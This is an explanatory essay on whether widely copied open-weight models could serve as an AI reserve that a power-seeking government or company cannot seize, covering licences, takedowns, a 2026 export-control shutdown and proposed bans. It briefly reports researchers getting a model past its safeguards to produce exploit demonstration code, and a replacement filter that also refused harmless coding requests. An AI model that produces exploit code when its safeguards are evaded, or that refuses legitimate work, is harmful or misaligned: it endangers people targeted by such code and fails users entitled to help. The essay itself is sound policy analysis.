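# Widely copied open-weight AI models as a reserve that no single actor can seize

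## Open-weight models and the argument that nobody can confiscate them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's models are well-known examples. A closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, stays on machines that its developer controls, and everyone else uses it through the developer's service.

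Most arguments for open release are commercial or scientific, but one is political. A ruler, group or company trying to use AI to make its power permanent could order a closed developer to cut off its opponents' access. Cutting off access to a model already stored on hard drives in dozens of countries would be much harder, because there is no single office to raid. On this view, the scattered copies are a kind of insurance against permanent rule. This is difficult to establish because it depends on separate facts about computer hardware, company incentives, the pace of AI progress and who gains most from a free download.

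### Weights, training and inference

A language model is a very long calculation. It takes in text as numbers, combines them with its weights through many layers, and produces a probability for every possible next fragment of text. Software picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Running a trained model this way is called inference.

Training happens earlier and sets the weights. The developer feeds the model a huge amount of text, measures how badly it predicts each next fragment, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on much less material, to change what it knows or how it behaves. A hospital might fine-tune a model on medical notes, and someone else might fine-tune the same model to stop it refusing requests.

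In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, puts the full cost of training a new frontier model in the billions of dollars. Copying the finished weights costs next to nothing. The largest version of Llama 2, from 2023, has 70 billion weights, which at two bytes each take up 140 gigabytes and fit on a portable drive.

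CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, defines closed models by the developer's control over both access and function. Under this definition, users may reach the model over the internet but cannot move it to their own machines, and the developer decides whether they may alter it. Users may not notice when the developer exercises that control. Konwinski recounts that Anthropic adopted a policy in 2026 that could silently worsen a product's answers for users who seemed to be training competing systems, then reversed it after researchers complained. Somebody resisting a government can use a closed model only as long as the developer, or whoever can give the developer orders, permits it.

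People often use "open-weight" and "open-source" interchangeably. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard in October 2026, Nathan Lambert, who builds such models, reserves "open source" for releases that include the training data and code along with the weights. EleutherAI's Pythia and the Allen Institute's OLMo meet this definition, while Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek do not. Someone who has only the weights can run the model and fine-tune it, but cannot repeat the training or look up what went into it.

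Meta released the first Llama in February 2023. Llama's licences are custom contracts, and the one for Llama 4 requires a "Built with Llama" notice and compliance with a list of forbidden uses. Alibaba followed with Qwen in August 2023, and DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund, published its first models that November. Lambert lists Qwen under the Apache 2.0 licence and DeepSeek under the MIT licence, although some earlier versions had stricter terms. Both licences let anyone use, change, sell and pass on the model if they keep the licence notice. Permissive terms matter in ordinary times, when they make it easy for universities and companies to take a copy and offer it to others, but people hiding from a government are unlikely to worry about a branding clause.

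### The reserve

The entrencher is the actor seeking permanent power, such as a president who intends never to face another election, a ruling party, or a company that the state can no longer do without. The challengers are the people and institutions that would resist or undo its rule, such as opposition parties, courts, journalists, foreign governments, and strikers. A reserve is the AI capability that challengers could still use after the entrencher has taken control of the institutions it can reach.

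A reserve can be unprofitable and nearly unused for years and still serve its purpose, if it works when challengers need it. A competitor in the market, by contrast, has to win customers, cover its costs and keep improving. It also has offices, bank accounts and executives that a government can seize.

Another option is a guarded backup, in which a trusted custodian, perhaps an allied government or a foundation, keeps a copy of a strong model in a secure place. The backup might be far better than anything on the open internet, since the custodian could hold a model that its developer never released. But the entrencher can threaten, bribe or replace the custodian. Scattered public copies avoid this risk because they have no custodian, but that also means nobody is responsible for maintaining them or making sure that the right people have one.

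For the scattered copies to work as a reserve, six things have to be true.

1. Published weights cannot be recalled. Once strangers have downloaded the file, the developer has no technical means of taking it back.
2. Many independent copies exist. "Independent" is a demanding word. If ten thousand companies rent the same model from three cloud providers, an entrencher has three doors to knock on.
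3. The people who hold copies can run them. This takes chips, memory and electricity, and the larger the model, the more of each.
4. The copies stay capable enough to matter. A stored file does not decay, but the models around it improve, and a fresh supply is no certainty. *Open Weight Durability* (2026) attributes the releases of recent years to conditions that could pass, among them overinvestment in AI and the wish of trailing companies to catch up.
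5. Publication helps challengers more than it helps the entrencher. Anyone can download the model, including the secret police, and the secret police usually have more computers.
6. The copies can be trusted. A developer, or a government leaning on one, may have shaped what the model will say or hidden some behaviour in it.

The argument needs all six premises to hold. If each had an independent 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all six were true would be about 26 per cent. This figure is only an illustration, because the premises are matters of degree and satisfying one can make another harder to satisfy. Far more people can hold a model that runs on a laptop than one that needs a rack of servers, but the smaller model can do less. Releasing a model without conditions spreads the most copies, but it also makes it easiest for the entrencher to get one.

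### Who has made the argument, and in what form

The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote the early analysis of openness and monopoly, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, in 2017, before open-weight language models were a subject of debate. He considered openness about source code, scientific results, data, safety methods, capabilities and goals. He thought openness might make it less likely that a small group would monopolise the benefits of AI. He also thought it would intensify competition around the arrival of advanced AI, and a developer in a close race may be unable to adopt any safety measure that takes time or reduces performance. Bostrom therefore treats protection against monopoly as one of several effects of openness, some of them bad. He says little about copies that survive a seizure of power.

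Most later advocates also stop short of that claim. Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, from October 2023, drew more than 1,800 signatures, including those of the Nobel laureate Maria Ressa and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. It warns that hasty regulation can concentrate power "in ways that hurt competition and innovation", and it calls for independent research, public scrutiny and lower barriers for new companies. It doesn't mention confiscation. Neither does AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), which warns of a "digital feudalism" in which small firms and public agencies rent their essential tools from a few companies. In that scenario, they depend on those companies, but law and elections still function.

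Konwinski's remedy for concentration is a research commons, a well-funded public effort that would let scientists work near the frontier without joining a private laboratory. He explicitly rejects openness at all costs. *Open-Weight Déjà Vu* recounts a July 2026 industry letter, signed by Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others, that urged Washington not to restrict open weights prematurely. Some of this advocacy is self-interested. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* remarks that Nvidia gains when many organisations train and run models but none is strong enough to design its own chips. That interest is a reason to check such claims, but they may still be true.

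Mark Zuckerberg's essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, which accompanied a large Llama release in July 2024, comes closer to the subject. He argued that open models would keep power from concentrating in a few companies, and that Meta needed to avoid depending on a competitor's closed platform. His reasoning about security, however, is almost the opposite of the reserve argument. If everybody has similar models, he wrote, governments and large institutions with more computing power can hold smaller bad actors in check. This reassures a reader who fears criminals, but the same advantage in computing power would also let a bad government hold its opponents in check.

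Among the advocates, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, comes closest to an argument about permanent rule. His *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) responds to a proposal to license the developers of the most capable models. Howard argues, roughly, that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never do harm, so a regime that insists on safety has to limit the public to a narrow service. People inside the companies would still have the full model and could use it to build better ones, which would widen the gap. He expects those who most want power to capture this advantage, and he believes that historically only violence has undone differences of that size. With AI and the surveillance needed to maintain control, he adds, even violence might fail.

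Howard also writes that models are "just a bunch of numbers" which thieves will copy and pass around, so attempts to control them are pointless. He still fears that a small group will keep the models to itself, because leaks favour people with money or few scruples, while law-abiding citizens go without. Public release would put both groups on the same footing. Howard uses the ease of copying to argue that licensing will fail, but he does not ask whether a dissident with last year's weights could do much against a state that has this year's.

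In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, uses a Chinese proverb about the emperor being far away to explain that even a despotic empire had distant places where its opponents could regroup, because rulers had limited attention and had to delegate. He warns that AI could overcome the limits on attention, and that with automated surveillance and robot soldiers, a political elite of 500 people, or even a board of five, could hold a whole country and stay "locked in" for good. He doubts that having many people and companies develop many AIs, so that none dominates, would be a stable solution. His evidence comes from Ethereum, where one program's share of the network fell from above 70 per cent to below 45, but only because people worked deliberately to reduce it. He expects superintelligent AI to be harder to balance, since the strongest system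 could use its lead to improve itself and pull further ahead.

Buterin's sequel, *d/acc* (2025), adds a second doubt. The name stands for decentralised, democratic, differential defensive acceleration, the idea that inventors should favour technologies that help people defend themselves without handing power to a central authority. Buterin writes that spreading AI without improving defence may prevent dictatorship by the particular group one fears. But where attack is easier than defence, people live with a constant risk of catastrophe, and someone can take power by offering protection and never give it up. If softer measures proved too weak, he would consider a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed off every week. He would exempt consumer machines, so a copy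 of a model could keep running on a laptop during such a pause but not in a data centre.

In a later essay on the balance of power, Buterin (2026) explains his worry. If an organisation with twice its rival's resources makes more than twice the progress, its lead grows, say from 2 times to 2.02 times in a year, until the largest organisation controls everything. Historically, large organisations' leads were limited because they were clumsy and their ideas leaked out. Automation reduces the clumsiness, and modern products let customers use a technology without letting them change or control it. So he wants societies to spread the means of production as well as the products. Open weights do this better than a subscription does, though the chips they run on are also means of production.

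Lambert sorts the supporters of open models by motive: business strategy, scientific progress, opposition to concentrated power, and the free software movement's older ideal of freedom. On concentrated power, he asks how anyone can trust one group to govern the technology. When he explains why he builds open models himself, he talks mainly about science, safety research and sharing the benefits.

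The plainest statements of the first premise come from writers who describe it as a risk or a difficulty. In a list of risks to American national security, CSET notes that nobody can later close or contain an opened model. AI Frontiers argues for openness but names the difficulty of withdrawing a model as one of the challenges for policymakers. In the reserve argument, the same fact counts as protection.

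### Competition and confiscation

The claim that open models keep markets competitive is easy to confuse with the claim that nobody can confiscate them, but evidence for one may not support the other. In a country where three companies sell nearly all AI services, competition has failed, but a million people could still keep unused copies of a decent open model. Conversely, ten closed developers could compete fiercely, with low prices and happy customers, but if they all had headquarters in one capital city, the government there could seize all their models with a single emergency decree.

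The best-known criticisms of openness respond to the claim that it promotes competition. *Open for Business* (2023) found that even the most open AI systems do not by themselves ensure democratic access or meaningful competition. Atkinson (2025) goes further and contends that open-source generative AI reinforces existing power structures. These criticisms bear on confiscation only where the same cause would both limit competition and make models easier to seize, and the obvious such cause is hardware. *All Watched Over* (2026) points out that the personal computers of the 1970s put computing into more hands, whereas AI is becoming larger and moving into ever bigger data centres. If only the owners of data centres can run a good model, both competition and the reserve suffer.

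### Absolute uses and contests

How useful an old copy is depends on the task. For some tasks, the model only has to be good enough to do the job. A model that can translate a legal notice, check a set of accounts for missing money or suggest a diagnosis from symptoms stays useful when a better model appears elsewhere. *d/acc* gives a good example in which a person in 2042 has an assistant that runs on a local machine and picks out the safest places to visit during an outbreak, a task with no opponent who reads the assistant's output and plans around it.

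Other uses are contests, in which the result depends on being better than an opponent. Examples include breaking into a defended network, competing with a propaganda ministry for public opinion, hiding from a system built to find people, and most of what armies do.

An absolute use of the stored copy succeeds when the copy is at least as capable as the task requires. Neither the copy's capability nor the task's requirement changes while the copy sits on a disk, so if the copy can do a task today, it can also do it in ten years. A contest depends on how the copy compares with the entrencher's AI, which keeps improving, so the copy can lose every contest even though its own capability hasn't changed.

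Open-weight models that run on a laptop can already handle many absolute uses, including a great deal of translating, summarising and programming. In *small personalized language models as a meaningful step towards a less dystopian future*, the machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel cites an index of benchmark results that puts Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, a small open model that runs at useful speed on a high-end laptop, at about the level of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a widely admired closed model from 2025. Raffel concedes that such indexes measure usefulness imperfectly.

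A task can change from an absolute use into a contest. Auditing a ministry's accounts is an absolute use until the ministry uses a better model to forge them, and then the auditor has to compete with the forger. A contest can also become an absolute use, which is a large part of what Buterin hopes for from defensive technology. If programmers can prove that a piece of software is free of some class of flaw, greater skill doesn't help an attacker exploit that class of flaw, and the defender needs only enough skill to finish the proof.

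### Three entrenchers

How much of a reserve survives also depends on how far the entrencher can reach. Three cases are useful for testing each premise.

The first is the ruler of a mid-sized country with a loyal police force, a national internet filter and no leading AI company. He can raid homes and universities, block download sites and jail people for possessing a model. But the developers, most of the copies and most of the world's data centres are outside his borders, and he probably depends on foreign suppliers for his own AI. Exiles can keep working, and someone can carry a copy across the border on a drive.

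The government of the leading AI state, the United States in 2026, is a much harder opponent. It can give orders to the companies that train the most capable models and to much of the industry that supplies their computing power. It can stop new releases and keep the best models for itself. It would still have no direct control over copies abroad or foreign developers. But its opponents at home would be using public models against private ones that may be well ahead, so they would suffer most in contests between the two.

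The last case is an actor with worldwide reach, which might be a state that has beaten its rivals, an alliance or a company. No such actor exists. Buterin has this case in mind when he writes of a regime with enough surveillance over the world to last forever. People would lose what helps most in the other two cases, a foreign country where they can run a model openly, and would have to rely on what they can hide. A file is easy to hide, but the machines that run a large model draw a lot of power and give off heat, and inspectors can look for both.

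## Attempts to withdraw, ban or switch off AI models

The reserve argument assumes that nobody can recall published weights. Developers and governments have acted against AI models several times since 2023, and news reports use "banned", "pulled" and "taken down" for nearly all of these actions. The words cover four different kinds of action, and a model that could not survive one kind may survive another.

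Seizing a copy means taking the disk or server that holds it. Police can seize copies only from people they can find, one person at a time. Removing a model from public sites stops new downloads from those sites but doesn't affect copies already downloaded. Banning possession or use makes holders liable to punishment but doesn't delete their copies. Switching off a service stops the machines that answer users' requests, which ends all use of a closed model at once.

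No government appears to have tried to seize the public copies of a language model. Developers have withdrawn models, politicians have proposed bans but mostly not enacted them, and there has been one very thorough shutdown.

### LLaMA and WizardLM-2

*Runaway LLaMA* recounts that on 24 February 2023 Meta offered the first LLaMA only to researchers at institutions, government agencies and non-governmental organisations who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. The model came in four sizes, the largest with 65 billion weights, or about 130 gigabytes. A week later, someone posted a link to the whole package on 4chan, an anonymous message board.

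Meta's model was shared through a BitTorrent link. BitTorrent cuts a file into small pieces, and everyone who downloads it also sends the pieces they already have to other people. The link contains little more than a digital fingerprint, which the software uses to find other holders and check that the pieces are genuine. There is no central server to shut down, and the file stays available as long as the people online have all the pieces between them. CyberScoop found the model easy to get from several torrents. Someone had also filed a request on Meta's GitHub page asking the company to add a torrent link.

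Users also put the model on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta sent both sites takedown requests. In a notice dated 20 March 2023, which GitHub published, a contractor acting for Meta (2023) complained that a repository named llama-dl and most of its forks, the copies other users had made of it, infringed Meta's rights. GitHub applied the notice to the entire network of 403 repositories. It had good reason to comply quickly, because US copyright law shields a website from liability for what its users upload if it removes the material promptly after a complaint.

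One letter removed the contents of 403 pages, but it did not affect the torrents or the copies on people's hard drives. Meta had no list of the people who had the file. Anyone who downloaded LLaMA that month and kept the file can still run it.

In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released WizardLM-2, a fine-tuned version of a model from the French company Mistral, and deleted it from GitHub and Hugging Face within hours. In an apology that Android Authority reproduced, the team wrote that they had not released a model for months and had forgotten a required step, toxicity testing, which checks how readily a model produces abusive or harmful text.

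Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 within a few hours of releasing it, but several people had already downloaded the model and uploaded it again to the same two sites, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. OctoAI, a company that rented out access to open models, explained in *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* that it had launched the model almost as fast as Microsoft withdrew it. OctoAI kept offering it with an "experimental" label and published its own toxicity results.

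Neither developer tried very hard, so these two episodes provide only limited evidence. Meta could use copyright lawyers but had no police powers. Microsoft was correcting a paperwork mistake, and because it had released WizardLM-2 under the Apache 2.0 licence, it had little legal ground for pursuing the people who put it back online. A government that can search homes and jail people would do better than either company, but it would have to act quickly. A 130-gigabyte file takes about three hours to download on a 100-megabit home connection and less than twenty minutes on a gigabit one, so a government that learns of a release even a few hours later would be too late to stop the first copies.

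### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On Tuesday 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, one underlying model under two names. Fable had strict safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time that Friday, the US Commerce Department sent the company an export-control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from both models, whether inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. By midnight, the company had disabled both models for all customers worldwide but kept its older models available.

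The order formally left Americans free to use Fable, but Anthropic cut off everyone. The order took effect immediately, and the company explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the Washington think tank R Street, points out that people open accounts with an email address and without showing a passport, that cheap software disguises a user's location, and that an American can pass the answers on to a foreigner.

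The US government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic considered this minor because every other model it tested could write the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. The government removed any danger this posed from Fable in a single evening, but it had no comparable way to remove it from Kimi.

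Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies the legal instrument as an "is informed" letter. In such a letter, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, privately tells a named company that it now needs a licence for some kind of transaction. This requires no new law, public list or hearing. The bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, later told a House committee that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and that the rules did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the letter the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

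It was also legally doubtful. Under US rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil can count as exporting it to that person's country. The *Harvard Law Review* essay argues that Fable's users receive answers to their questions but never see the model's weights, source code or design. The bureau had earlier said that potential access to a technology does not count as its release. Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory might send the model millions of questions and train its own model on the answers, but the essay finds this hard to reconcile with the bureau's older rules for software. A lawsuit filed on 23 June raised similar objections.

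None of this kept Fable running. Anthropic said in the same statement that it disagreed with the order and that it was complying. A good legal argument would help even less against a ruler who controls the courts or can outlast them, because the order only has to take effect on the evening it arrives.

The presidential adviser David Sacks said the White House had first asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix or withdraw Fable, and that Amodei had declined, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). OpenAI, by contrast, released its GPT-5.6 model only to a small set of approved customers after a government request, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

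On 26 June, the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos again. Four days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and Fable returned on 1 July. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but also refused harmless coding requests more often. The company promised government testers earlier access to its strongest models, dedicated staff and significant computing power. A government that can switch off a company's best product is in a strong position to request such commitments, though some of these extended nearly two years of cooperation, and outsiders cannot tell how much Anthropic would have offered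 anyway.

An elected government acted on a reported security flaw and backed down within three weeks, so this was not an attempt at permanent rule. The episode matters as evidence because the government needed so little effort to act. R Street warns that any later administration could use the same tool against any laboratory that becomes inconvenient. It also notes that in February 2026 the president had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to loosen contract terms that barred their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

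### What one letter could do to public weights

One letter was enough because Anthropic controlled the only lawful copies of the weights, or at least the terms on which Amazon, Google and Microsoft could serve them from their own data centres. It was an American company with a known address and a great deal to lose. Its users abroad had no copy of the weights and could only use the models remotely. According to SiliconANGLE, the British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of hospitals and companies in Britain had lost access overnight. No British court or minister could have restored that access.

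Suppose Anthropic had instead published Fable's weights on the Tuesday. On Friday, the same letter could have made it delete the download page and stop running the model on its own servers. But a British hospital that had downloaded the weights on Wednesday would still have had a working model on Saturday. People with copies would not need to know about the letter, and the company could not retrieve those copies even if ordered to. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) concludes that export controls on published models have to work at other chokepoints.

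American law has also treated public weights more leniently. Export regulations exempt software that its owner has already distributed widely. In January 2025, the Biden administration restricted exports of the most advanced models' weights, but *The Open Weight Paradox* points out that the rule exempted any model its developer had published, including Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that the benefits of allowing publication "currently outweigh the risks". The Trump administration rescinded the whole rule that May. Such an exemption helps companies that obey the law, and a government could quickly repeal it, but a hospital that had already downloaded a model would still be able to run its copy.

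The difference is smaller for the many people who use an open model through a hosting company, because an order to that host would cut them off just as fast. Unlike Fable's users, who could only switch to a different model, they could then move to another host, perhaps in another country, or download the weights themselves if they had the machines to run them.

Some competitors used the shutdown to promote their own models. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) notes that the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the shutdown, under the permissive MIT licence, and advertised it as free of borders. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Qwen. The paper describes both releases as responses to Washington. Large models can't be trained overnight, so the shutdown can have affected only the timing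 and marketing.

### Can a developer revoke an open licence?

A developer might regret releasing a model, or a government might press it to withdraw one. The developer's ability to do so depends on whether a copyright owner can revoke an open licence for people who already have the work.

Many Qwen models are covered by the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" copyright licence to anyone who follows its conditions. A separate patent licence ends for users who sue claiming that the work infringes a patent. If Alibaba took Qwen offline, it is fairly clear that someone with an Apache-licensed copy could still lawfully upload it elsewhere.

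The MIT licence, which DeepSeek and Z.ai have used, is only a few sentences long and doesn't mention revocation. That leaves some room for argument in the United States, where courts have sometimes let people withdraw permission they gave for free. Courts are less willing to allow this when the recipient has relied on the permission or accepted conditions in return. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a federal appeals court recognised that open-source developers can gain economically from a licence's conditions even when no money changes hands. A developer trying to cancel an MIT licence would probably find it hard to win in court, and none of the big model developers seems to have tried.

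Under its custom licences for Llama, Meta can terminate the agreement with any user who breaks the terms, and that user must then delete the model. Meta could not use this power to recall Llama from everyone, because it applies only to users who have broken the terms.

Developers can publish their next model on stricter terms, or not publish it, but the permissions they gave for earlier models remain in force. Whether copyright covers model weights is also unsettled, because an automatic process produces them and copyright protects what human authors create.

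The people who downloaded LLaMA from 4chan never had a valid licence, and the model still ran perfectly well. A good licence also does not protect anyone from a new law. Qwen's licence gives users Alibaba's permission, but a parliament can still make using the model a crime. Licences matter to organisations that have lawyers. Those organisations also own much of the hardware and employ many of the people who know how to run large models, so a threat to them can weaken the reserve even if it never reaches individual users, such as a student in Nairobi.

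### Proposals to ban Chinese models

In January 2025, after DeepSeek's success had startled investors, US Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri introduced a bill to separate American AI from Chinese AI. Among other things, it would have banned the import of AI technology developed in China, with penalties of up to twenty years in prison and a $1 million fine, taken from export-control law. Critics pointed out that downloading DeepSeek could count as importing it. The bill did not become law. Because the ban applied to imports, the legal position of someone who had downloaded a model before it began would have been unclear.

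SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, other tech giants caution against open-source AI ban in open letter* (2026) cites a report that the US Commerce Department considered blocking access to Chinese companies' models in 2025. By June 2026, an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than a hundred other Chinese firms to the Entity List, the government's main export blacklist. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

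In July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that approached the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Officials then took up the subject again. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) lists three measures they were reportedly considering: putting the developers on the Entity List, restricting government purchases, and issuing cybersecurity warnings. All three would discourage companies from using Chinese models without banning them outright. A ban could be nearly impossible to enforce because the weights are downloadable, according to a headline in Uko's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (2026).

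An Entity List designation seems unlikely to block American access to a laboratory's published weights, although ChinaTechNews describes it as a way to block access to the laboratory's technology. The list restricts what people may send to a blacklisted company without a licence, and downloading a file from a public website sends the company nothing of value. Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, has been on the list since January 2025, and seventeen months later it published GLM-5.2 for anyone to download. A listing can still make American banks and cloud providers nervous about having anything associated with the company in their systems.

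A government could get closer to a ban by making hosts liable for harm done with the models they distribute. A hub facing an open-ended damages claim over Kimi would have the same incentive GitHub had with LLaMA to remove the files before examining the claim. But this would only remove Kimi from public sites, and people who had already downloaded it would still have their copies.

Technology companies responded on 24 July with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It began with 25 signatories and had 235 by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). OpenAI and Google, which sell closed models, joined late. The signatories opposed premature restrictions and asked for computing power for start-ups and researchers and for shared training data and tools. They acknowledged as a drawback what the reserve argument takes as its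 first premise, that developers cannot control weights after release, and added that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They also warned that a few closed models create "single points of failure", but they were referring to breaches, misuse and weak competition and did not mention government intervention. Willison did connect the warning to government intervention, and thought the worry about a ban reasonable after what had happened to Fable.

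The signatures also matter because Hugging Face, Microsoft, Amazon and Google run much of the infrastructure through which Americans find and use open models. A government that wanted to suppress those models would need these companies' help, and in July they were publicly on the other side. It is unclear whether they would stay there after an order with criminal penalties, since GitHub, which Microsoft owns, took down 403 repositories over a copyright notice.

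By the autumn, policy had moved towards government purchasing. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found in mid-October that the feared new Entity List action had not come and that the commercial market remained open to Chinese models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported on a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. On 1 October, two representatives introduced the China FIREWALL Act, which would forbid federal agencies to use or buy AI models from "foreign entities of concern" and require them to remove any they already had. The ban would also cover software built on such models, so an American company could not sell the federal government a product that contained a Chinese model.

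The Senate's proposed defence bill for 2027 goes further on derived models. Zhou describes a section that would bar the Defense Department from using models associated with ten Chinese developers, as well as models substantially derived from them by fine-tuning, distillation, quantisation or merging. The aim is to stop a contractor from renaming Qwen and continuing to use it. Neither this section nor the FIREWALL Act was law when Zhou wrote. Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, record that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, while the Senate's version had passed committee.

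Enforcing any of these measures requires knowing which models are running and where. In November, a joint report from two House committees (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was "hard to track". One group of its recommendations is headed "Know What Is Running". The committees' chairmen compared the situation to that of the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE. American carriers kept buying the companies' equipment after a congressional warning in 2012, and removing it took years and cost taxpayers billions of dollars.

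The comparison with phone masts is only partly right. Inspectors can find a mast more easily than a fine-tuned copy of Qwen, which looks like any other large file once it is renamed. But a company that decides to comply can do so more easily, because it has no physical equipment to replace and can often switch its software to a different model in days.

### Deterring users without finding their copies

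The best reply to the first premise is that an actor trying to entrench its power may not care about the copies on a few thousand hard drives. It only needs to frighten companies, hosts and universities into leaving those copies unused.

People will keep using a banned model if the benefit to them is larger than the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught. Suppose a company saves $2 million a year by using a banned Chinese model, but would lose a $10 million government contract if caught. If it thinks the chance of that is one in two, its expected loss is $5 million and it will stop. A company is likely to be caught, because its employees talk, its auditors read logs and its investors ask questions. A person running a small model on an offline laptop leaves much less evidence.

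The House investigation illustrates how little searching is needed to find open-weight models in use at companies. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which owns the coding tool Cursor, briefed the lawmakers on how they had built Chinese models into their systems. The resulting report named the three companies and cautioned American firms against the practice.

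Meta's licence influenced academic researchers even when anyone could get LLaMA by torrent. In the spring of 2023, the academic team behind Vicuna, a popular fine-tuned version of LLaMA, complied with the licence by releasing only the differences between its weights and Meta's. Users had to obtain the original weights themselves.

Zhou expects procurement rules to have a similar effect beyond their wording. Defence contractors, suppliers to federal agencies and firms in regulated industries may drop Chinese models altogether, because maintaining separate versions of a product for the government and other customers is a nuisance. But Washington had been threatening action since 2025, and the House committees still found that the models were widely used at the end of 2026. Threats alone do not seem to outweigh the models' low price. How American companies would respond to a ban with prison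 terms is unknown, though few would probably defy it.

If they did give in, the reserve would lose a lot. The files would survive but gradually become harder to use. Newcomers would have to find a torrent or a foreign hub. People with the weights of a very large model but no data centre could not run it once hosts refused them service, and engineers would lose daily practice with the models.

Deterrence, however, works worst on people who have already decided to break the law. Amodei made this point about criminals when he objected to a ban on Chinese models, saying that "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". It also applies to resistance movements, since people who risk prison by printing a newspaper will not be much deterred by an additional charge for possessing Qwen.

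The effect of a threat also depends on which hosts it can reach. The ruler of a mid-sized country can frighten his own universities, but hosts abroad have little reason to comply. The US government can also frighten many foreign companies, because they want American customers, cloud services and bank accounts. It has much less influence over Chinese hubs, as Zhipu's experience on the US Entity List suggests. An actor with worldwide reach could threaten every host.

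Gradual restriction may be the most worrying case. A government trying to entrench itself could move one lawful step at a time, beginning with a procurement rule, adding liability for hosts a year later, and then requiring a licence to possess a large model, each time with a plausible security reason. Courts, newspapers, opposition parties and universities are the challengers one would most want to have a working model, but they generally obey the law, so they would delete their copies while they still trusted the government.

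## How many separate copies exist, and of which models

The second premise of the reserve argument is that many independent copies exist. Download figures, which run into the billions, count requests to a website. A single request may leave behind no copy or ten thousand, so these figures don't show how many copies exist.

Nearly all the published figures come from Hugging Face, an American company that runs the largest download site for AI models. By the end of November 2026, the site hosted more than three million public models, according to a Chinese news article, Ifeng's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026).

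### Counting Qwen

In mid-August 2026, Alibaba announced that its Qwen models had passed 3 billion downloads, a total reached over the previous six months according to Rai (2026), *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*. A day earlier, Hugging Face's summer report had given 2.045 billion Qwen downloads for the year so far. TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* points out the mismatch and notes that Alibaba runs its own hub, ModelScope, whose traffic Hugging Face cannot see. ModelScope may well account for the difference of about a billion, but neither article breaks down Alibaba's figure, so outsiders can't check it.

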